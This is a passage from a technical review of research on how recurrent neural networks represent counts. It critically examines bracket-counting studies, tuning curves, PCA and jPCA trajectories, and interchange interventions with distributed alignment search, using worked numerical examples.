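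Fun and colleagues attributed the GRU's shrinking steps to its single update gate, which cannot add new information without erasing some of the old. They tested this by giving the GRU separate gates for keeping and adding information, but the modified cell did no better than the ordinary two-unit GRU. The single gate may still explain the shape of the plotted steps, but replacing it did not make the GRU count like an LSTM.

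In $a^n b^n$, the count equals the number of symbols read during the a's. The two can be told apart during the b's, when the number of symbols read keeps rising but the LSTM's cell state returns to its starting level.

### Several counts in one network

A harder test is to make the count rise and fall many times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues did this with balanced brackets in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019). The count is the number of brackets still open. Their hardest counting task interleaves six kinds of bracket in one sequence. At each step the network has to predict which closing brackets could come next, so it needs a separate count for each kind.

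Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs with eight units on 30,000 sequences of up to 50 symbols, containing six kinds of brackets. On new sequences of 52 to 100 symbols, the median LSTM got 98.1 per cent entirely right and the median GRU 85.1 per cent. They then plotted the cell state of an LSTM against the number of open brackets of each kind. Six of the eight units each followed one of the six counts.

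The number of elapsed steps cannot explain why a unit closely follows one of the six bracket counts over a long sequence, because the counts rise and fall at different times and at most one changes at any step. Such a unit must carry information about that kind of bracket. Suzgun and colleagues also found other units that tracked the length of the sequence, which is the signal easiest to mistake for a count.

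The evidence consists of plots from selected networks with perfect test scores, without a measure of how closely each unit followed its count. The plots also don't show whether the networks used these units, and such plots can mislead, as the failed swap of two count-like LSTM units showed. The case that a network used its counting unit is stronger for the smallest network that Suzgun and colleagues trained, an LSTM with a single unit that learned sequences with one kind of bracket. The unit's value went up with each opening bracket and down with each closing one, and the network had no other unit that could hold the count.

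### Where long counts drift

A unit can appear to count perfectly on short sequences and still make a small error at every step. El-Naggar and colleagues (2022) trained single-unit networks on sequences of up to 50 brackets of one kind and tested them on sequences of 1,000. On average, LSTMs made their first mistake at symbol 917, ReLU networks at 872 and GRUs at 473. Only one of the 30 networks, a ReLU network, got any of the long sequences entirely right, and it did so for 4 per cent of them.

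El-Naggar and colleagues used sequences of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones to see how the counts went wrong. A correct counter returns to zero at symbol 1,000.

- Most LSTMs failed shortly before symbol 1,000, which suggests that their counters reached zero too early.
- Most ReLU networks failed at symbol 1,000 itself, when the counter should have been at zero and presumably was still above it. Others failed earlier.
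- GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, as if their downward steps were too large at high counts.

The LSTM errors are consistent with a very slight leak in the counter. If each bracket moves the counter by exactly 1 but the forget gate is 0.99996 instead of 1, the counter holds about 495 after 500 opening brackets and returns to zero after about 490 closing ones. The same leak would shift a count of 20 by less than 0.02, too little to see in a plot or cause a mistake. LSTMs and GRUs also did better when the brackets came in shorter runs, as expected if the error grows with the count. The ReLU networks' failures did not depend on bracket depth.

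El-Naggar and colleagues inferred these drifts mainly from where the outputs failed and did not record the counters. They also briefly inspected the LSTMs and found that few had any fully saturated gates, which supports the explanation.

### Tuning curves

In the studies so far, researchers looked for a unit whose activity rises and falls with the count. Neuroscientists often record many cells at once and ask how each cell's activity depends on number. A cell's tuning curve is its average activity for each number. Some cells respond most to one number and less to numbers further from it, while the activity of other cells rises or falls steadily as the number increases.

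*Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi, 2026) applied this approach to a network that counts up to ten objects. A robot arm visits the objects one by one while a camera on its wrist takes a picture at each step. A two-layer LSTM with 512 units per layer receives the pictures, processed by an image-processing network, and the angles of two of the arm's joints. The LSTM predicts the arm's next position at every step and names the number of objects at the end. Unlike in the matching task, training gives the network the correct number as a label.

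In the first LSTM layer of a network with perfect test accuracy, Shangguan and colleagues found 144 units whose activity rose with number, 140 whose activity fell and 228 without significant selectivity. They also show three units with peaks at 2, 5 and 8. They describe the responses of the rising and falling units as logarithmic, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation the fitted curve explains) of 0.90 and 0.89, and compare them with logarithmic responses to number in monkey and human brains.

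The fit does not support that description. If a unit's activity rises by the same amount with each number from 1 to 10, a logarithmic curve still fits it with an $R^2$ of 0.91. Without a linear fit for comparison, an $R^2$ of 0.90 is therefore not evidence against an evenly spaced code.

The criterion for a "number-selective" unit is also weak. Shangguan and colleagues divide the standard deviation of each unit's tuning curve by its mean and select the units above the 90th percentile, so about a tenth of the units in any network qualify, even an untrained one. This ratio also becomes very large when a unit's mean activity is near zero, which is common in an LSTM because the hidden state $h$ can be positive or negative.

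An untrained network can produce similar curves. Suppose each unit keeps 0.8 of its old value at every step and receives a constant input, positive for about half the units and negative for the rest. After $n$ steps, a unit's activity is proportional to $1 - 0.8^n$, rising if its input is positive and falling if it is negative. A logarithmic curve fits this activity over the first ten steps with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Shangguan and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found number-tuned units in untrained image-processing networks, but they do not compare their own network with an untrained one in their main text.

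### Distances between numbers

If a network arranges numbers along a line, its states for 4 and 5 should be closer together than its states for 4 and 9. To test this, Shangguan and colleagues averaged a layer's activity for each number from 1 to 10, measured the distance between every pair of averages, and correlated these distances with the differences between the numbers. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. The correlation was between 0.66 and 0.76 in both LSTM layers under every training condition. They interpret this as a mental number line, like the one psychologists have proposed for people.

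One can work out what this measure would give for some simple arrangements of ten states:

| Arrangement of the ten states | Correlation with numerical distance |
|---|---|
| Equal steps along a straight line | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic steps along a straight line | 0.85 |
| Steps of 30.6° around a circle | 0.88 |
| Every step in a new direction, perpendicular to all earlier ones | 1.00 |
| Robot network, as measured | 0.66 to 0.76 |

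A high correlation therefore doesn't imply that the states lie along a line. The states in the fourth row move in a new direction at each step and share no axis that represents number, yet their correlation is as high as that of a perfect line. The measure mostly detects whether the state keeps moving away from its earlier positions. The robot network had a lower correlation than all four simple arrangements, so its states followed a less regular path, but the correlation doesn't show the shape of that path.

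Shangguan and colleagues also found that the representations of neighbouring numbers lay closer together as the numbers grew larger. They connect this with Weber's law, under which the ability to tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. A logarithmic curve explained 45 per cent of the variation in these distances and a straight line 25 per cent, so neither fitted well. Small numbers were also more common in the training data, which Shangguan and colleagues acknowledge may confound their comparison with children's development. The distances would also shrink in any network whose state approaches a limit, as in the untrained units above, whatever the network had learned.

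As a control, Shangguan and colleagues shuffled the arm positions across training examples so that the positions no longer matched the pictures, and the correlations hardly changed. This is good evidence that the arrangement does not depend on accurate information about the arm, but it does not test whether the arrangement reflects number.

Testing that would require varying the number of steps separately from the number of objects, because the arm visits one object per step and a network that only kept track of time would show the same order. The order could also come from the pictures. A network that saw a single picture, with no memory of earlier ones, named the correct number 97.6 per cent of the time when trained on all the data. The LSTM may therefore get much of its information about number from the image-processing network instead of building it up object by object.

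### Rotation or a clock

A trajectory shows the order in which the states occur, which is lost when they are averaged for each number. Because 512 units are too many to plot, researchers usually reduce them with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the recorded states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting the states in order along the first two or three directions gives a principal-component trajectory.

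Shangguan and colleagues saw curved trajectories and analysed them with jPCA, a method that neuroscientists developed to study the motor cortex during reaching. After reducing the states with PCA, one fits a matrix $M$ that predicts the direction and speed of movement from the current position:

$$\dot{x} = Mx, \qquad M_{\text{skew}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the change in the state $x$ per unit of time. The part $M_{\text{skew}}$ describes pure rotation, because the movement it produces is always perpendicular to the current position. jPCA then finds the plane in which the rotation is fastest and plots the trajectory there.

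The robot network's states turned by about 0.6 to 0.8 radians per step, or one full circle in 8 to 10 steps. A trajectory's final angle increased by 30.6° per object, and its correlation with the number of objects was 0.974. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that the network counts by going around a circle once, with the angle encoding the count.

The correlation between angle and count adds little to the finding that the state rotates. If the state turns at a steady rate and the arm visits one object per step, the final angle has to increase with the number of objects. A state that turned at the same rate regardless of the objects would give the same result, and Shangguan and colleagues suggest that the rotation may be a general "clock" for progress through a sequence. The rotation could also explain why some units are most active at particular counts. When a state moves around a circle,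 the activity of each unit follows a wave, so different units peak at different counts.

A PCA plot can curve without any rotation in the network's state. In the fourth arrangement in the table, every step goes in a new direction and the state never turns back. PCA still places its ten states in order along the first component and in a U-shape along the second, and these two components capture 78 per cent of the variation. To show that a network counts by rotating, researchers therefore need to compare its path with smooth paths that involve no rotation.

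Shangguan and colleagues report that rotation explained 100 per cent of the fitted dynamics in every network. The linear model fitted much less well in some cases, with an $R^2$ as low as 0.35 in the second layer of networks with a pretrained image processor. A score of exactly 100 per cent under all conditions is also hard to interpret, because a fit that allows only rotation would always produce it.

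### Out and back in the matching task

The matching task is a better test of the clock explanation, because the count has to fall again as time passes. Grant and colleagues recorded the hidden states of a GRU trained on the Multi-Object form, with 15 trials for each quantity from 1 to 20, and plotted them along the first two principal components.

During the demonstration, the state moves along a line, one step per item. At the trigger it jumps perpendicular to the line, then moves back along a second, parallel line with each response. The state's position along the lines corresponds to Up-Down's Count, and which line it is on corresponds to Phase. The state of the two-unit LSTM in *Counting in Language with RNNs* followed much the same path, although its strings had no trigger to mark the turn.

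A clock alone cannot produce this pattern, since it would keep moving in the same direction after the trigger. The pattern also fits Up-Down better than Up-Up. In an Up-Up network that stored its two counts along different directions, trials with 2, 8 and 16 items would start the response phase at three different points, leave the first line along parallel paths, and end at three different points. In an exact Up-Down network, all trials return along the same path, so a 16-item trial passes through the same states as an 8-item trial once eight responses remain.

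Although the items in this task are of three kinds, chosen at random, the GRU's state advances along a single line in the plot. The GRU may also store the kinds in directions that the plot leaves out. Grant and colleagues show the trajectory of only one network, so we cannot tell from the plot how common the pattern is. A GRU trained on the Same-Object form of the task took a different path, so the pattern depends on the form of the task.

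PCA has a more basic limitation, which more networks or better plots would not remove. It ranks directions by how much the states vary along them, but states can vary a great deal along a direction without affecting the output. In the invented network with two counting units, only unit $a$ determines when the responses end, and unit $b$ has no effect on the output. If $b$ changed in steps ten times as large as those of $a$, the first principal component would lie almost entirely along $b$. The plot would show the states moving out and back along a clean line, but this would reflect almost only the activity of $b$.

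## Replacing the count inside a single network

The line that the count follows in a principal-component plot may come from units that don't affect the output. Interchange interventions can test this by copying part of the hidden state from one run into another.

Knowing which part to replace is difficult. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the results of many interventions to learn which part to replace. Grant and colleagues used DAS to test the Up-Down and Up-Up programs on networks trained on the matching task.

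### One intervention, step by step

1. Choose a program and one of its variables, such as Up-Down and its Count.
2. Run the network on a target sequence and stop at a random step. Suppose it has read three items, the trigger and one response, so the Count is 2 and the Phase is 1.
3. Run the same network on a source sequence and stop at another random step. Suppose it has read five items, so the Count is 5 and the Phase is 0.
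4. Rotate both hidden states with the same matrix $Q$. If the hypothesis is right and $Q$ is well chosen, some of the rotated coordinates hold the Count and the others hold everything else.
5. Overwrite the target's count coordinates with the source's.
6. Rotate the result back and put it in place of the target's hidden state.
7. Let the network continue, and compare its output with what the program does after the same change. With a Count of 5 and a Phase of 1, Up-Down makes five responses and ends.

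Steps 4 to 6 amount to one formula:

$$h^{v} = Q^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q\,h^{\text{trg}} + D\,Q\,h^{\text{src}}\big)$$

Here $h^{\text{trg}}$ and $h^{\text{src}}$ are the target and source states, $h^{v}$ is the new state, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $D$ has a 1 on its diagonal for each coordinate to swap and zeros elsewhere. Since $Q$ is a rotation, it preserves angles, so the directions that carry the Count must also be perpendicular to all the others in the original hidden state.

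If the target run stops during the demonstration, more items have to follow before the trigger. Grant and colleagues chose the number of additional items at random and kept the total within 20. For example, if the target has read two items and its Count is replaced with 1, then after two more items and the trigger the network should make three responses instead of four.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions after which the network behaves as the program predicts. Grant and colleagues counted an intervention as successful only if the network got every response and the end token right, so stopping one response early counted as a failure.

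### Two units and a 30-degree rotation

In an invented network with two units, the Count and the Phase lie along perpendicular directions, tilted by 30 degrees from the axes of the units:

$$h = \text{Count}\cdot(\cos 30^\circ, \sin 30^\circ) + \text{Phase}\cdot(-\sin 30^\circ, \cos 30^\circ)$$

Rotating the state back by 30 degrees recovers both variables:

$$\text{Count} = 0.866\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2, \qquad \text{Phase} = -0.5\,h_1 + 0.866\,h_2$$

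The table shows the target and source from the steps above, followed by the target after three different swaps.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Count | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.23 | 1.87 | 2 | 1 |
| Source | 4.33 | 2.50 | 5 | 0 |
| Target with the source's count coordinate | 3.83 | 3.37 | 5 | 1 |
| Target with the source's unit 1 | 4.33 | 1.87 | 4.7 | −0.5 |
| Target with the source's unit 2 | 1.23 | 2.50 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

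Only swapping the count coordinate changes the Count to 5 without changing the Phase. Swapping unit 1 brings the Count close to 5 but also moves the Phase from 1 to −0.5, so the network would probably continue as if it were still in the demonstration. Swapping both units would copy the entire source state, so the network would behave exactly as it did in the source run, whether or not it stored the Count separately from the Phase.

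Geiger and colleagues give a similar example, a two-unit network that computes whether two inputs are both true. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the sum of the two units exceeds 1.8. When only the second input is true, the units' values are −0.34 and 0.94. Replacing the first unit's value with the one from a run in which both inputs are true changes −0.34 to 0.60, but the sum is then 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". Changing the first input to true should have made the output "true". If the units' values are rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap, the swaps work for every pair of inputs.

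### Fitting the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so DAS finds one by gradient descent on the next-token loss, using the program's predicted sequence as the correct answer. The network's weights stay fixed and only $Q$ changes.

Grant and colleagues fitted each rotation on 10,000 interventions and kept others for validation and testing. Separate test data matter because a rotation has so many adjustable numbers that it could fit peculiarities of its training interventions. A rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 of these numbers, and 4,096 of them determine which 64-dimensional subspace is swapped.

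DAS doesn't determine how many coordinates to swap. Grant and colleagues tried two values, 16 and half the size of the state, and reported the better result. An initial search had shown that the number made little difference. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant called Boundless DAS, which learns this number with a mask whose values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

A successful swap of 16 or 64 dimensions shows that the hidden state divides into two perpendicular parts, one of which carries the count without the phase. It doesn't show that the count lies on a single line. The part that carries the count may also contain directions that have no effect on behaviour.

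### Which program the networks follow

Grant and colleagues trained five seeds for each combination of cell and task. With a rotation as the mapping, they obtained these IIA values for the two forms of the task that use different tokens for items and responses:

| Program and variable | GRU, Multi-Object | LSTM, Multi-Object | GRU, Single-Object | LSTM, Single-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down: Count | 0.946 | 0.993 | 0.908 | 0.989 |
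| Up-Down: Phase | 0.937 | 0.991 | 0.889 | 0.991 |
| Up-Up: Demo Count | 0.481 | 0.542 | 0.606 | 0.409 |
| Up-Up: Resp Count | 0.417 | 0.537 | 0.477 | 0.439 |

A swap with no effect would score about 0.08 for the Count and 0.50 for the Phase. These are the proportions of pairs in which the source and target already have the same value, since Grant and colleagues drew quantities uniformly from 1 to 20 and then picked a random item or response within each sequence. Although the GRU's two Up-Down scores are almost equal, the one for the Count is therefore much stronger evidence.

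High scores for the Count and the Phase are not enough to show that a network follows Up-Down, because a network that follows Up-Up could achieve them too. Suppose the target in an Up-Up network has read three items and made one response, so it holds 3 and 1, while the source has read five items and made no responses, so it holds 5 and 0. If the swapped subspace includes both numbers, the target now holds 5 and 0 and makes five responses, as Up-Down predicts for a Count of 5. Geiger and colleagues found a case of this kind in a language model, where a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another actually held the identities of the two words separately.

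The evidence against Up-Up is therefore the low scores for its own variables. In an Up-Up network, DAS could replace the Demo Count without changing the Resp Count. This worked in only about half of the Multi-Object interventions on the trained networks, even though DAS could search for a suitable subspace as freely as it had for the Count.

A score of one half is also weaker evidence of a separate Demo Count than it seems, because the Count and the Demo Count are equal throughout the demonstration. If both runs stop there, swapping either one has the same effect. Grant and colleagues removed cases in which the number of responses would exceed the number of items, and in about 30 per cent of the remaining cases both runs are in the demonstration. In a few others, the two swaps happen to give the same result, so swapping the Count in an exact Up-Down network would score about one third on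 the Demo Count test. The trained networks scored somewhat higher, perhaps because they kept a trace of the original set size or because DAS found a swap that exploits the test better than simply swapping the Count.

Earlier results for smaller networks follow the same pattern. In *Symbolic Variables in Distributed Networks that Count* (2024), Grant, Wu and colleagues trained GRUs with 20 units on the Multi-Object form. They tested swaps of ten rotated dimensions on the four quantities left out of training. The IIA was 0.94 for the Count and 0.91 for the Phase, compared with 0.40 and 0.35 for the two Up-Up counts.

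All these comparisons depend on the mapping being a rotation. With a more flexible linear mapping, even the Up-Up variables score above 0.9 in Multi-Object networks.

### Why swapping single units fails

Swapping the raw values of selected units is a special case of the formula in which $Q$ is the identity matrix. The failed swap of two count-like units in a 20-unit LSTM was an example. Its IIA was 0.399, well above the 0.08 expected from a swap with no effect, so the two units probably carry part of the count. But in an LSTM of the same size, Grant and colleagues used a linear mapping to find a single direction, spread over all the units, that transferred the Count with an IIA of 0.826.

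In the 30-degree example, unit 1 also follows the count closely. Its value rises by 0.87 with each item, falls by the same amount with each response, and shifts by only 0.5 at the trigger. It would look like a counter in a plot, but swapping it disturbs the Phase and leaves part of the Count in unit 2.

### States that never occur in normal running

An interchange intervention combines parts of two hidden states, and the result may be a state that the network would never reach naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states that fill a disc of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from one point and the second from another can produce a point outside the disc, as far as $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They prove that enough swaps will produce a state outside the natural range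 unless that range is a box aligned with the swapped coordinates.

An exact Up-Down code is the discrete version of such a box. Every Count from 0 to 20 occurs with both values of the Phase, so every swap produces a state that also occurs when the network runs normally. The two counts of Up-Up form a triangle, because there are never more responses than items. A swap could produce a state with two items and five responses, the kind of case that Grant and colleagues removed. Real hidden states have many more dimensions than either program, and their parts may not fit together so neatly.

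A swap that takes the network outside its natural range can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. In the invented network described earlier, unit $a$ counts and determines when the responses end, while unit $b$ follows the count without affecting anything. Suppose the network also has a unit $c$ that keeps whatever value it has, and the responses end when $a + 2c$ reaches 0. In normal running $c$ is always 0, so adding it changes nothing.

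DAS could rotate $b$ and $c$ by 45 degrees and swap the coordinate $(b+c)/\sqrt{2}$. If the target has a count of 3 and the source a count of 7, the swap changes $b$ from 3 to 5 and $c$ from 0 to 2. Since $a$ is still 3, $a + 2c$ is now 7 and the network makes seven responses. The same happens for any pair of counts, so the IIA is perfect. But the swapped direction combines $b$, which never affects the output, with $c$, which never varies in normal operation, and leaves out $a$, the unit the network uses to count.

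Grant, Han and colleagues call interactions of this kind pernicious and say that Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed DAS can produce them. If a swapped state differs from natural ones only in the behavioural null space, they consider the difference harmless to claims about the network's overall behaviour. They tested three intervention methods, including Boundless DAS, and found that each produced swapped states farther from natural states than natural states were from each other. They stress that this alone does not make the methods invalid. In a language model with seven billion parameters, an extra loss term brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

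Grant, Goodman and McClelland do not report such distances for their counting networks. Their IIA values are therefore better evidence that one can control the networks' behaviour through a count-like subspace than that the networks normally store the count in exactly the fitted subspace.

### Errors that grow with the numbers

Grant and colleagues tested interventions in a Multi-Object GRU with 128 units, using target counts from 1 to 20 and source counts spread over that range. The IIA fell fairly smoothly as the counts became larger and as the difference between source and target grew. In a discrete program, any value can replace any other equally well, so they call the network's underlying variable "graded" or "symbol-like".

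They compare this pattern with the size and distance effects found in experiments with people. It matches the size effect, because people also find large numbers harder, but it is the reverse of the distance effect. People are slower to compare numbers that are close together, whereas the interventions failed more often when the counts were far apart.

A graded code is one possible explanation. As the count rises, a GRU unit approaching a limit changes less with each step, so a small error in the swapped state is more likely to turn a large count into a neighbouring one.

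Grant and colleagues also point to uneven training data. A network passes through the small counts in every sequence but reaches the large counts only in some. The data used to fit the rotation are uneven for the same reason. About 61 per cent of the sampled positions have a count of 5 or less, and only 5 per cent have a count of 15 or more. In 10,000 training interventions, both counts would be 15 or more about 24 times on average. Grant and colleagues did not test whether this imbalance causes the errors.

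A shortage of data explains the effect of size more easily than the effect of distance. Pairs whose counts differ by at least 10 make up about 15 per cent of the interventions, so DAS has many examples of them. The two effects are hard to separate, though, because a large difference requires at least one large count.

A slightly wrong rotation could produce the distance effect even if the network's own code were exact. Suppose DAS finds a rotation of 32 degrees instead of 30 in the two-unit example. Each unit of difference between the source and target counts then shifts the Phase by 0.035. A difference of 3 shifts it by 0.1, but a difference of 15 shifts it by 0.52, which can be enough to turn one phase into the other. Failures would become more common with distance even though the Count and the Phase were perfectly separate in the network. A smooth decline in IIA therefore does not prove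 that the network's count is graded.

### Width and training

Grant and colleagues also trained Multi-Object GRUs with hidden states of different sizes. Many sizes could solve the task, but wider networks tended to have a higher IIA for the Count. They speculate that in a larger space the subspaces of two variables are more likely to be perpendicular, as a rotation requires. This is true of random directions, although training doesn't choose directions at random. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.22 for 20 units and 0.09 for 128.

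The effect of width also seems to depend on how the networks were trained. The 20-unit GRUs of 2024 had an IIA of 0.94 for the Count, almost the same as the 0.946 of the 128-unit GRUs of 2025. The 2024 networks were trained with a higher learning rate and received their own predictions as input during the response phase, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the 2024 result shows that 20 units can be enough for a nearly separable count.

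Task accuracy and IIA for the Count began to rise and levelled off at about the same times during training. If the networks had first learned a separate routine for each quantity and merged them later, IIA should have lagged behind accuracy. Grant and colleagues interpret this as a sign that networks tend to use a single strategy from early in training.

Grant, Wu and colleagues make two stronger claims in their 2024 paper. One is that IIA rose before accuracy in every network, which might suggest that the count variable appeared before the networks could do the task. But IIA could also have risen first because it is an easier test. An intervention during the response phase often leaves only a few tokens to predict, whereas a trial counts as accurate only if the network gets the whole response right.

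The 2024 paper also reports that the IIA continued to vary after the networks had mastered the task, and presents this as evidence that the representation lies on a continuum. The 2025 paper found relatively little change once both curves had levelled off. Some of the variation in the 2024 paper may have come from the measurement, since each saved version of a network needs a fitted rotation and the fits can differ in quality. Refitting the rotation several times for the same saved network would show how much the fitting contributes. Both papers support the parallel rise, but continued change after mastery is less certain.

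### Separate subspaces in other tasks

A rotation can isolate the count only if the network stores it perpendicular to the phase, and nothing in the matching task requires this. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, offer a reason to expect it. They trained networks on sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. At each step, they encoded the five outputs together as one of 432 tokens, so no token revealed that there were five processes.

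To predict the next token, a network has to track what the sequence implies about each process. A joint code for all combinations would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate codes would vary in ten, two for each process. Transformers settled at about 11 dimensions, counted as the principal components needed to explain 95 per cent of the variation. The main directions of the five codes were also nearly perpendicular to one another.

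Recurrent networks showed the same tendency more weakly. A simple recurrent network with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units about 16, compared with about 136 for a joint code by the same measure. Neither network had enough units for the full joint code. A network with 256 units did, but its activity was still much closer to the separate codes. LSTMs used more dimensions than simple networks of the same size. In all of these networks, a linear formula could recover the state of each process.

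The saving would be smaller in the matching task. A network that gave each of its 42 states its own direction would vary in 41 dimensions, whereas separate codes for the Count and the Phase would need at most 21, or two if the Count lies on a line.

In the theory of Shai and colleagues, separate codes lose no information as long as a token's effect on each part doesn't depend on the other parts. The Multi-Object form meets this condition because an item always adds 1 to the Count, a response always subtracts 1, and the trigger changes only the Phase. In the Same-Object form, a token's effect on the Count depends on the Phase. With a rotation, the GRUs trained on this form scored only 0.37 for the Count, though the LSTMs still reached 0.96.

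Shai and colleagues measured the angles between subspaces in transformers, and they did not study counting or replace any activity. Their results make separate subspaces for the Count and the Phase more plausible in recurrent networks, but the evidence that the matching networks use such subspaces comes from the interventions.

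## How much freedom the fitted mapping should have

In the Same-Object form of the matching task, one token serves for both items and responses. GRUs and LSTMs both learned it almost perfectly. But when Grant and colleagues fitted a rotation and swapped the Count, the IIA was 0.958 for the LSTMs and 0.370 for the GRUs. Either the GRUs kept no separate count, or a rotation was the wrong kind of mapping to find the one they kept. When the mapping could be any invertible linear one, the GRUs' IIA rose to 0.991. However, this kind of mapping also fitted Up-Up, the rival program with two rising counts.

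| Program and variable | GRU, rotation | GRU, linear | LSTM, rotation | LSTM, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down: Count | 0.370 | 0.991 | 0.958 | 0.992 |
| Up-Down: Phase | 0.373 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.991 |
| Up-Up: Demo Count | 0.250 | 0.974 | 0.860 | 0.985 |
| Up-Up: Resp Count | 0.402 | 0.981 | 0.801 | 0.970 |

The GRUs' rotation score for the Phase is surprisingly low, since a swap with no effect would score about 0.50. A rotation could have reached that level by swapping only directions that don't affect behaviour. Either the GRUs had too few such directions, or the fitting stopped at a poor solution, in which case a better-fitted rotation could score higher.

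In the LSTMs, the results did not clearly favour one program even when the mapping was limited to a rotation. Up-Up's two counts scored 0.86 and 0.80, compared with 0.54 for both in the Multi-Object LSTMs.

### A GRU that starts again at the trigger

A plot of one Same-Object GRU along its first two principal components suggests why a rotation did badly. During the demonstration, the state moves along a line, one step per item, and at the trigger it jumps to a parallel line, as in the Multi-Object GRU. But it lands at the start of the new line and moves in the same direction instead of turning back. Its speed during the responses and the point where it stops depend on the number of items. Since the GRU receives the same token in both phases, one movement with an adjustable speed may be easier to learn than a reversal.

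Grant and colleagues wrote a third program, Increment-Up, to describe this path. Its Progress variable starts at 0 and goes up by 1 for each item. At the trigger, Progress returns to 0 and the step size changes to $20/N$, where $N$ is the number of items. The program ends the sequence when Progress reaches 20. After four items, Progress goes through 5, 10, 15 and 20, while after ten items it goes up in steps of 2. The program reproduces the GRU's variable speed but not its variable stopping point.

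Swapping Progress in the plotted GRU gave an IIA of 58.1 per cent with a rotation and 89.4 per cent with a linear mapping. In a Multi-Object GRU, a linear mapping gave 72.2 per cent. Each result comes from a single network.

Increment-Up cannot work from Progress alone. At a Progress of 10, a four-item trial has two responses left and a ten-item trial has five, so the program also needs the step size $s$. From these two numbers one can recover both of Up-Up's counts:

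$$\text{Demo Count} = \frac{20}{s}, \qquad \text{Resp Count} = \frac{\text{Progress}}{s}$$

Increment-Up and Up-Up therefore hold the same information in the response phase, but converting one into the other requires division, which a linear mapping cannot do. If a network stored only Up-Up's counts, each along a straight line, a linear mapping could isolate them exactly but could only approximate Progress. The linear scores fit this pattern, although the plotted path looks more like Increment-Up.

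### Variables that are not perpendicular

The mapping that raised the GRUs' scores is a linear alignment function:

$$z = X(h + b)$$

Here $X$ is an invertible matrix and $b$ a vector of constants. To guarantee that $X$ has an inverse, Grant and colleagues build it by multiplying a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive by a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal. The swap works as before: map both states, exchange the chosen coordinates and map the result back. The constants $b$ cancel out, which leaves

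$$h^v = h^{\text{trg}} + X^{-1} D X\,(h^{\text{src}} - h^{\text{trg}})$$

When $X$ is a rotation, $X^{-1}DX$ is an orthogonal projection, so the directions that change are perpendicular to those that stay the same. If $X$ can be any invertible matrix, the two sets of directions need not be perpendicular.

A made-up network with two units shows the difference. Unit 1 holds the Count minus twice the Phase, and unit 2 holds the Phase. The target has a Count of 2 and a Phase of 1, so its state is (0, 1). The source has a Count of 5 and a Phase of 0, so its state is (5, 0). A swap that leaves the Phase unchanged can change only unit 1.

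- A rotation that changes only unit 1 has to copy its value from the source. The result is (5, 1), which is a Count of 7, so the network makes seven responses instead of five.
- A linear mapping can use $h_1 + 2h_2$ as its coordinate for the Count. This is 2 in the target and 5 in the source, so the swap adds 3 to unit 1. The result is (3, 1), which is a Count of 5 and a Phase of 1.

The rotation fails here only when the two runs are in different phases. The Same-Object GRU undergoes this kind of shift at the trigger. Its state returns to the start of a line, so the change of phase also moves it along the direction that the count had followed.

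The improvement is unlikely to come from memorising the training interventions, because the scores come from interventions not used for fitting. The unrestricted linear mapping also has only twice as many adjustable numbers that affect the swap as a rotation has. When 64 of 128 dimensions change, it has 8,192, since the directions to change and the directions to keep can be set independently of each other.

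Grant and colleagues claim only that one can recover distinct Count and Phase variables from the Same-Object GRUs with a linear mapping and use them to control the networks. They do not claim that these GRUs have such variables in the way that the Multi-Object networks do.

### One state, two programs

Write $C$ for the Count, $D$ for the Demo Count, $R$ for the Resp Count and $P$ for the Phase. At every step,

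$$C = D - R$$

Suppose a network stores $D$, $R$ and $P$ along three directions $u$, $v$ and $w$. Since $D = C + R$, the same state has two descriptions:

$$h = D\,u + R\,v + P\,w = C\,u + R\,(u+v) + P\,w$$

A linear mapping can use either. If the target has read three items and made one response, and the source has read five items, the swaps work as follows:

| Coordinates | Number swapped | Target before | Target after | Responses still due |
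|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ and $R$ | $D$ | $D = 3$, $R = 1$ | $D = 5$, $R = 1$ | 4, as Up-Up predicts |
| $C$ and $R$ | $C$ | $C = 2$, $R = 1$ | $C = 5$, $R = 1$ | 5, as Up-Down predicts |

Both swaps succeed in the same network. A rotation is more selective because if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, $u$ and $u+v$ cannot be. A rotation can therefore isolate $D$ from $R$ or $C$ from $R$, but not both.

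The reverse does not hold. In an exact Up-Down network, the state after three items and one response is identical to the state after two items and no responses. Under Up-Up, setting the Demo Count to 5 should lead to four more responses in the first case and five in the second. No mapping can produce two different results from the same target and source states, so an exact Up-Down network could not come near an IIA of 0.97 for the Demo Count.

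The Same-Object GRUs reached 0.974, so their hidden states must hold more than the Count and the Phase. When $C \geq 1$ responses are still due, the original set could have had any of $21 - C$ sizes, from $C$ to 20. With one response left, there are 20 possible sizes, so the state must hold up to $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits in addition to the Count. Over the whole response phase, keeping track of the original size gives Up-Up 230 pairs, compared with Up-Down's 21 values.

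The Multi-Object GRUs also carried much of this information, since a linear mapping gave 0.917 for the Demo Count and 0.922 for the Resp Count. They retained information about the set size even though the Count is enough to solve the task.

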